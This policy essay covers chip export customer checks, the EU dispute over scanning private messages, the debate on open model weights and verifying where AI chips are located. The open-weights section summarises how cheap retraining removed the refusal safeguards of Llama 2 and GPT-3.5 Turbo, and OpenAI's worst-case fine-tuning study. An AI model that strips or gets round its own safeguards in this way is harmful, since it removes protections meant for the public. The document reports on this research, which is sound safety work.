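In January 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security added customer checks to a rule on chip exports. Chip buyers had to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. License applicants also had to list any remote users located in China, Russia and six other places, or with a parent company headquartered there.

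A much wider rule took effect on November 19. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba would have to identify their end users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries, or to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. The requirement stays with the chips after the sale. A data center that bought them lawfully may need a license later if it takes on more Chinese customers, so operators have to keep checking who their customers are.

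The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost around $13 million. They would need about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The rule's threshold is therefore far lower than the order's, but still far above anything an individual would rent.

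This rule raises a milder form of the problem with the 2024 proposal. It counts computing power in aggregate, across a data center or several linked ones, so an operator close to the limit has to know which customers to include in the total. Because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, the operator would have to trace the ownership of every corporate customer, including the small ones, to be sure of the total. But the rule concerns companies, which have much less claim to anonymity than individuals do, and it does not require a person renting one server to show a passport.

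In 2024 the department asked for comments before imposing any duty, but the November rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to object to the threshold or to how the bureau adds up customers.

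## Scanning private messages, 2021 to 2026

Since 2022 the European Union has been negotiating the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, a law on searching private messages for child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it as a child protection measure, not an AI safety one, six months before ChatGPT came out. It matters to the AI disputes because it is the best-documented test of automated scanning of conversations. Companies that use the EU's exemption for scanning messages must report what they find and how often they are wrong. A company that searches chatbot conversations for planned violence must also find a few dangerous messages among an enormous number of harmless ones.

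The dispute concerns two laws. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging and webmail, which removed the legal basis for scanning that some companies already did. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let them continue voluntarily. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2025), it aimed to oblige services to detect, report and remove images of child sexual abuse, and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them.

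### How software detects abuse

The most reliable method detects copies of known images. The software calculates a hash, a short string of numbers, from each picture. An ordinary hash such as MD5 changes completely if one pixel changes, but PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, is designed so that a resized copy gives nearly the same numbers as the original. The service compares each hash with a database of hashes from images that a child-protection organization has verified as abuse, and flags any match. This method cannot detect abuse images that are not in the database.

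To find new abuse images, developers train a classifier on pictures that people have labeled. The classifier scores each picture by how closely it resembles abuse, and the company flags pictures that score above a cutoff it chooses. A lower cutoff catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, such as family photographs of children in the bath.

Grooming detection applies a similar method to text, or to data about who contacts whom. The current version of the exemption, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), limits grooming detection to indicators such as a difference in age and the likely presence of a child. The tools may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out the substance of a conversation. A person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company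 reports it, but the company can report a match with a known image without this check.

Searching chatbot conversations for planned attacks is much more like detecting grooming than matching images. There is no database of known dangerous conversations to match against, and a novelist may write the same sentence as someone planning a murder.

### Scanning on the phone

All three methods need readable content, so on an end-to-end encrypted service they would require client-side scanning. When someone attaches a photo, the app calculates its hash or runs a classifier on it before encrypting the message. If the app finds nothing suspicious, it encrypts and sends the message as usual. If it flags the photo, it can also alert the company or the police. The encryption still works, but people other than the recipient may learn what was in the message.

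In August 2021, Apple announced the best-known system of this kind, which would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, rather than messages. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a scrambled list, which could include only images that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. The phone would then upload the result in a form Apple could not read. Apple could decrypt the results only once an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then check the pictures before the company reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

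Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's operating system and produced two quite different images with the same hash. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. It postponed the system in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

In October 2021 fourteen security researchers, most of whom had also written *Keys under doormats*, published a wider critique called *Bugs in Our Pockets*. According to a summary in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), they regarded scanning on people's own phones and computers as a form of mass wiretapping. Police normally need a reason to search somebody's belongings, but this software would search everybody's. Whoever controls the list of material to search for could add a banned political cartoon, and users could not tell because they would see only numbers.

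The researchers also pointed out that offenders would have the scanner on their own phones and could keep altering an image until the scanner missed it, much as Blaze had tried made-up blocks on the Clipper chip until one passed. Someone malicious could also send a victim harmless-looking pictures that the scanner would flag.

Apple's threshold and human review would have filtered out many accidental matches, but engineering cannot determine who will control the list in ten years. In 2023 Apple told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others. Apple never launched the system, so nobody found out whether governments would have made those demands.

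### Rare crimes and false positives

A detector's accuracy figures can mislead when what it looks for is very rare. A service might carry a billion messages a day, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are illegal. A detector that catches 99 percent of those would flag 990. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the innocent messages, it would produce about a million false positives, roughly a thousand for every correct flag. An employee who checked one flag a minute for eight hours a day would find no illegal messages on most days, and the company would need about 2,100 such employees to check every flag.

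Catching the one percent of illegal messages that the scanner misses would add only ten correct flags. Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more, but the rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for even half the flags to be correct.

Image matching seems to produce far fewer wrong flags. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its second evaluation of the temporary exemption, gives Google's results. In 2023 Google's hash matching flagged 1,576 items, and human reviewers could not confirm 18 of them, or 1.14 percent. In 2024 they could not confirm 10 of 1,834. If the service in the example had Google's 2023 error rate, its 990 correct flags would come with about 11 wrong ones instead of a million. That is roughly one mistake in 90 million messages. But the service could correctly flag 990 messages only if nearly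 all the illegal messages contained known images.

The result also depends on whose messages the software searches. Suppose police used the first detector, with its 0.1 percent error rate, only on suspects, and one in 100 of their messages was illegal. Out of a million messages it would correctly flag 9,900 and wrongly flag 990, so ten flags in eleven would be right. This is a practical argument for scanning only suspects, in addition to the privacy argument. But scanning only suspects would never uncover an abuser whom nobody already suspected.

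### Error rates in practice

The hypothetical rate of one illegal message in a million is not far from Microsoft's figure. In 2023, Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 per million.

The figure of a million false positives is harder to reconcile with reported results. Yubo, a social app that scans for new abuse images and grooming, told the European Commission that its moderators took no action on 20 percent of flags in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024. Those error rates are many times higher than Google's but far below a thousand wrong flags for every right one. Grooming may be far more common on Yubo than in ordinary messages, which would reduce the share of wrong flags. Yubo may also have set a high cutoff and missed many cases, but the evaluation gives no count of missed cases. The scientists who oppose scanning therefore have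 a sound point about rarity, but the 0.1 percent error rate is only an illustration.

Meta's figures look best but are probably the least useful for judging accuracy. It acted on 3.6 million items from EU users in 2023 and reversed about 11,600 of those decisions after appeals, which it reported as an error ratio of 0.32 percent. That ratio counts only mistakes that users appealed and Meta then admitted. Microsoft told the Commission that it did not have enough data to calculate an error rate.

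Police figures are much less favorable. Companies send most of their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organization that forwards them to police around the world. Germany received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, and its federal criminal police, the BKA, found that about 48 percent did not involve a crime under German law. Irish police received 4,192 in 2020. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained a breakdown showing that about 20 percent contained abuse material and that police classed 11 percent as false positives.

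A report can be accurate and still not concern a crime, for instance when national laws define illegal images differently, but opponents often count every such report as a scanning error. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for Germany's Pirate Party and a leading campaigner against the law, cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for an "actual error rate" of 50 to 75 percent. Swedish authorities told the European Commission that not all the reports they receive reflect crimes under Swedish law, and that several may concern the same user. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024 after receiving 10,918 reports. NCMEC's reports also include material from social media and other services, so they do not measure the scanning of private messages alone.

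Google's one percent and Germany's 48 percent can therefore both be correct, though the distinction will not comfort an innocent person in either group whose family photographs have reached the police.

None of this shows how many children the scanning protects. In 2024, Austria received 18,276 NCMEC reports and identified six child victims through such reports. Finland counted 1,045 victims of online abuse that year, and Germany counted over 19,000 but could not separate those it found through scanning from the rest. According to Breyer, the Commission conceded that it could not clearly link convictions to companies' reports. The Commission called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exemption was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate. After four years of scanning under the exemption, this data is a weak basis for making it permanent,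 but it doesn't show that scanning fails, since many governments did not keep the necessary records.

### The child-protection case

Counting rescued children also leaves out part of the benefit. Pictures of a child's abuse may circulate for years, and the EU's exemption recognizes that victims suffer again when people share them. Matching can remove copies even if police never identify the child or the sender. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online abuse images, argued in November 2025 that this technology is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. Google's error figures support the claim of effectiveness fairly well.

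Police rely heavily on the reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million of them for 24 European countries in 2025, and its director feared that investigations would slow sharply if scanning lost its legal basis (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services had already fallen from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Supporters of scanning conclude that abuse is continuing undetected. Breyer concludes that voluntary scanning is becoming obsolete and that governments should focus on targeted investigations.

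A coalition of child-rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024, although part of the rise may reflect a May 2024 US law requiring companies to report such cases. Grooming is the hardest part of the dispute. Detecting it might stop abuse before it starts, whereas image matching mostly finds records of past abuse. But grooming detection also makes many more mistakes and requires examining what people write to each other.

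### The EU negotiations

National governments spent more than three years failing to agree on compulsory scanning. The European Parliament's 2023 position would allow scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. In the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, a July 2025 draft limited compulsory scanning to images and web links, dropping text and audio. Nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries still objected (Help Net Security, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). They wrote in a letter that detection on the device "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption however engineers build it (quoted in Breyer, *‘Danger to Democracy’*).

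Denmark, which was leading the Council's talks, again failed to find a majority and made scanning voluntary (TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts*). The governments approved that version on November 26, 2025. Critics quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) feared that companies would be pressured into scanning, and objected to the draft's age checks.

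Meanwhile, the temporary exemption, which the EU had already extended once, was due to expire on April 3, 2026. The Commission asked for two more years. Parliament offered an extension to August 2027, but would have allowed searches for new images and grooming only after a report about a particular case. Parliament's talks with EU governments failed on March 16. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*), and the exemption lapsed.

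On April 4 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning despite the expiry of the ePrivacy derogation, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They blamed the EU for an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty. If they had stopped, the gap might have shown what happens to investigations without scanning.

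In July the governments sent Parliament a new exemption. Because this was the second reading, Parliament needed an absolute majority of its members, 360 votes, to reject or amend the text (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026)). On July 9, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, so it survived. Parliament did gather enough votes to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. The governments accepted that change, and the exemption now runs until April 3, 2028, and does not cover WhatsApp or Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

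In separate negotiations on the permanent law, the two sides had provisionally agreed by June to leave out encrypted content. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described their main remaining dispute as whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan those under suspicion. Parliament, the side more protective of privacy, wanted compulsory scanning because a judge would limit it to particular people. It also wanted searches only for known images, with approval beforehand. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming.

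A sixth round of talks at the end of September produced no agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November, the governments were apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Ireland, which now leads the Council's talks, denied contacting the leaders of Parliament's political groups.

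Encryption then came back into dispute. A document leaked on December 1 showed that Ireland had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German bar association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, also argued that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. Von Raumer would presumably object even if the software made no mistakes, so better error figures could not settle this part of the dispute.

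Nearly 600 scientists urged the governments to abandon scanning the messages of people who are not under suspicion (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). But the Internet Watch Foundation pressed Ireland for a deal, warning that children's safety was at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay" (O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The negotiators plan to finish on December 8, 2026. If they fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary exemption until April 2028.

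### Bills in the United States

American law requires companies to report abuse material they know about but does not make them search for it. Bills in Congress would encourage them to search by exposing them to lawsuits. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, would remove part of companies' immunity from suits over what their users post. Opponents feared that companies would give up end-to-end encryption to avoid being sued. The STOP CSAM Act, introduced in 2023, would let victims sue companies directly. A company could defend itself by showing that it could not remove the material without breaking encryption, but EFF objected that proving this might require an expensive lawsuit. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both bills in 2023, but neither reached a full Senate vote in that Congress. Sponsors introduced the STOP CSAM Act again in 2025.

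## Whether publishing model weights adds danger, 2023 to 2025

Message scanning and identity checks both rely on a company between people and the service they use, but no company is in that position when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Civil-liberties groups like open-weight models partly because of this, which is also why safety groups worry about them. Between 2023 and 2025 the two sides argued mostly about whether these models added any danger yet, and researchers ran experiments to find out.

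### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can quickly withdraw the model, ban a user or add a safeguard. It has no such control over copies that people have downloaded. Even if websites remove the files, users can still share them. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked about a week later.

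Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little more training can undo this. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes how researchers at MIT spent $200 on computing to remove Llama 2's safeguards. The altered model answered virology questions even when the user announced a plan to release a bioweapon. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the whole Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million, about 30,000 times as much as removing the safeguards.

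Closed models have a similar weakness. CDT (2024) cited an experiment in which retraining on fewer than 100 harmful examples largely removed the safeguards of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain. But OpenAI could screen the examples customers sent or stop offering the service, while Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's machines.

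Losing this control also has benefits. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to an AI company, and an individual can ask about an illness without leaving a record on someone else's server. Users can also change rules they disagree with, whereas only the developer of a closed model decides what it may discuss. Startups can build on a model they could never afford to train. The privacy has limits, because the largest models need more hardware than most people own. Many users rent it, and some hosting companies can see which models their customers run.

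Open weights also help outside researchers. CDT described a study in which GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's service showed them only a small part of the model's calculations. They could have examined all of those calculations in an open-weight model.

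### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues thought that people disagreed about open models partly because they compared the models with different things. For example, an open model may explain how a virus spreads, but Wikipedia may explain it too. They proposed six steps that anyone warning of a danger should work through, and applied them to sexual images made of people without their consent.

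The analyst first identifies who would do the harm and how. In this case it is mostly individuals or online groups, who make sexualized images of celebrities or people they know. The second step is to describe how much of the harm already happens without open models. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram, which relied on older techniques, had produced over 100,000 of them, all of women. The third step covers existing defenses, such as a nonprofit that coordinates removal of known images from social media.

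The fourth step is to ask how much risk open models add. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models add a lot, because people can adapt one to depict a particular person and pass it to others who have no technical skill. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can recall the image models, many of which run on a laptop, but websites can remove versions made for this purpose. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions, including that people will go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones have better safeguards.

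Using the same steps, the paper found little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. That finding assumed that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift much as models improved. Both are harder to assume now that AI agents find unknown flaws themselves. The paper also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies it checked had incomplete analyses. Those six had not shown that open models made the dangers worse, though the dangers could still be real.

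Under the framework, whoever wants a restriction should produce evidence first, which suits the civil-liberties side. Its 25 authors included staff from CDT, Meta and Hugging Face. They acknowledged that it cannot be used to weigh a model's benefits against its risks or to deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out the possibility of AI systems taking control from people, which some safety organizations fear most.

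### Early tests in biology

The first experiments on AI and biological weapons compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked through five tasks that together covered how to make and release a biological weapon. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

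RAND, a research institute, gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan an attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts who judged the plans found no significant difference between those from teams with a model and those from teams without one.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found these results only partly reassuring. In OpenAI's study, biologists with GPT-4 scored higher on all five tasks than those without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tasks were independent, that would happen by luck about once in 32 trials. But the same people did all five tasks, so the tasks were not independent, and luck is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests. Each group had only about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The center also noted that no study had tested a model trained specifically on virology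 papers.

An attacker with a good plan still needs laboratory skills and equipment to make a weapon. The center accepted this but expected the obstacle to shrink as researchers became able to rent automated laboratories remotely. These experiments also tested models that are now obsolete.

### The NTIA consultation

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to report on open weights. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, asked for comments and received 332.

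EFF, CDT, Mozilla, Fight for the Future and 19 other organizations signed a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). They asked for policy based on "clear evidence of marginal risks" and favored enforcing laws against particular harms, such as discrimination, over restricting general-purpose software. They conceded that openness sometimes worsens AI's risks. In its own comment, CDT wrote that the case for a substantial marginal risk from existing or imminent open models "has not yet been adequately made".

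Unlike civil-liberties groups that favored open models, EPIC recommended neither open nor closed models and described the privacy and bias problems of each. Some of the strongest support for openness came from businesses with a financial stake in it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned officials to be wary of AI companies that called open models dangerous in order to escape competition. The warning may be fair, but the firm invests in companies that build on open models.

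On the safety side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Johns Hopkins wanted the government to consider whether narrow export controls on models with worrying biological abilities might be justified in future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in MIRI (2024) that current models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that their usefulness to outside researchers was a reason to make them more open. For later models, it wanted a precedent that developers publish weights only when they can be confident that doing so will cause no significant harm.

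MIRI and CDT were therefore fairly close on the facts in 2024. They disagreed mainly over the burden of proof. CDT wanted the government to show a danger before restricting publication, while MIRI wanted developers to show that their models were safe before publishing them.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) adopted a strict version of the marginal-risk test. It counted a risk only if open weights posed more of it than each of three alternatives: closed weights, search engines or smaller models, and open models people could already download. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict weights if a model crossed them. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness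 in AI* and a statement from Public Knowledge, another signer of the joint letter, welcomed the report.

NTIA recognized that proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might come only after publication, because researchers mostly test models that developers have already released. It proposed testing the best closed models, since open ones tend to reach the same abilities months or years later, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". In March, MIRI had estimated from earlier models that this interval was about two years. Meta's Llama 3.1, released a week before NTIA's report, roughly matched GPT-4 only 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

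The government did not keep to NTIA's neutral position. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to encourage open-weight models.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to regulate large AI models before the evidence was available. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test the model and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill also included a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model.

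Most of the dispute over open weights concerned two clauses. The first required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Nobody can shut down copies on strangers' computers, so critics feared that the clause would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Wiener amended it to cover only copies the developer controlled. This met the objection but excluded the copies that safety groups worried about most.

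The other clause let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose failure to meet these duties led to deaths or serious damage. The duties also covered versions that other people had altered, unless those people had spent at least $10 million on further training. Removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost $200, so a developer who published weights would have had to anticipate almost anything strangers might do with them.

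The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Supporters argued that a company able to spend $100 million on a model could afford to test it, and that irreversible mistakes in particular should be prevented in advance. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Mozilla and two open-source AI organizations, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, jointly raised concerns. Opponents compared the clause to blaming toolmakers for what buyers do with their tools, and predicted that cautious companies would stop publishing weights.

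The bill accounted for marginal risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Unlike the encryption rules of the 1990s, it did not require official approval before a release. But a developer could not know how a court would apply "reasonable care" after a disaster, and that uncertainty might have discouraged publication as much as a license requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His veto therefore did not settle the argument about open weights. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but contains neither of the disputed clauses.

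### OpenAI's worst-case test

By 2025 closed models were giving more worrying results. In May Anthropic reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. In July OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. On NTIA's reasoning, open models would probably reach similar capabilities before long.

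In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied what a capable attacker could turn gpt-oss into, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier safety tests had mostly measured models as their developers left them, but this team retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained one version, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking puzzles.

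Even then, the retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

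This was much better evidence than what NTIA had, because it directly addressed users' ability to alter an open model. But OpenAI tested its own product and then decided for itself whether to publish it. The result also shows only what one team achieved with mid-2025 methods, and people can keep improving a published model for years.

Comparing each new model with other open models also lets small increases in danger add up. If each developer may publish a model that is 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available, the danger doubles after about 15 releases. NTIA had warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. OpenAI's comparison with the High level avoids this problem because that level doesn't change when other companies release models.

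### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Refusals are easy to remove because the withheld knowledge is still in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by a team that included researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether developers could keep that knowledge out from the start. The team removed material that could help with biological threats from the training text, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Software searched the text for suspect terms, and a classifier then judged the flagged passages. The filtering took less than one percent of the computing used for training.

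The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics and as well as before on unrelated ones. The team then attacked the models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, roughly 2,000 books' worth. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods.

Filtering has a large gap, however. When the researchers gave a filtered model the missing information, as a search tool might, the model could use it. A determined attacker can also collect the excluded material and train the model on it. Johns Hopkins described a case of such retraining in 2024. The developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Within a month of its release, somebody had retrained it on protein shells from a family of viruses that infect humans. That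 user had no harmful purpose, but the case shows that others can undo a developer's decision to exclude data.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, with about a seventeenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it learned. Still, unlike most safety measures in this dispute, filtering makes misuse harder without requiring anyone to identify users or read their conversations.

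### What further experiments could settle

Several disagreements from these years are factual. A large enough trial can show whether a particular model helps beginners more than a search engine does, and testers can measure how much retraining a safeguard survives. Anthropic's trial produced roughly the kind of evidence CDT had asked for, although it tested a closed model.

Experiments can show danger more reliably than safety. MIRI pointed out that a test is reassuring only if the testers got everything out of the model that an attacker could, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next year. That is a good reason to test before release and to be cautious in doubtful cases. It doesn't show how long to wait, and in the meantime hospitals and outside researchers go without the model.

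Agreeing on the size of the risk would not end the dispute either. If everyone agreed that releasing a certain model had a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic, some people would accept that chance so that anyone could use a capable model without a company watching. Others would refuse it because the people who might die had no say in the release.

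## Verifying where AI chips are, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can take back published model weights, but training a leading model or serving one to millions of people still takes thousands of advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China to limit their military use and keep an American lead in AI. The restrictions work mainly at the point of sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. With location verification, the chips would supply some of that information.

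### How many chips reach China illegally

Smugglers often buy servers through a shell company in a country where the sale is legal, then ship them on. This is hard to detect from invoices. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Nvidia said customers centralize their invoicing there. The practice is legal, but it makes a smuggler's order hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced other routes into China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

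Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is probably the most careful estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, for 2024 alone, was around 100,000 chips, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

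Individual prosecutions cover a tiny part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips (Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025)). AI Frontiers describes another case, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, at roughly $37,000 each. At that price, the network in the Justice Department's case would have smuggled about 4,300 chips, less than one percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. American authorities also hide tracking devices in some chip shipments, but only those they are already investigating, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

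The two sides once disagreed about whether AI chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Both sides now agree that smuggling happens, but estimates of its size still differ more than fivefold.

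### Timing a chip's reply

In the best-known method of location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, measures how long a chip takes to reply to it. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number digitally, using a secret key that the manufacturer has built into it, and sends the signature back. The landmark checks the signature with a matching public key, which can only confirm signatures, not create them. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's secret key.

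Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If *t* is the round-trip time in seconds, the greatest possible distance to the chip is

distance ≤ ½ × *t* × 200,000 km

A reply after 10 milliseconds leaves time for a round trip of at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

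The chip is usually closer to the landmark than this bound, because cables take detours and the chip needs a little time to sign. These delays make the circle around the landmark larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it. The bound assumes the signal travels through fiber. Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so an inspector who suspected a smuggler of building such a link would have to allow 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

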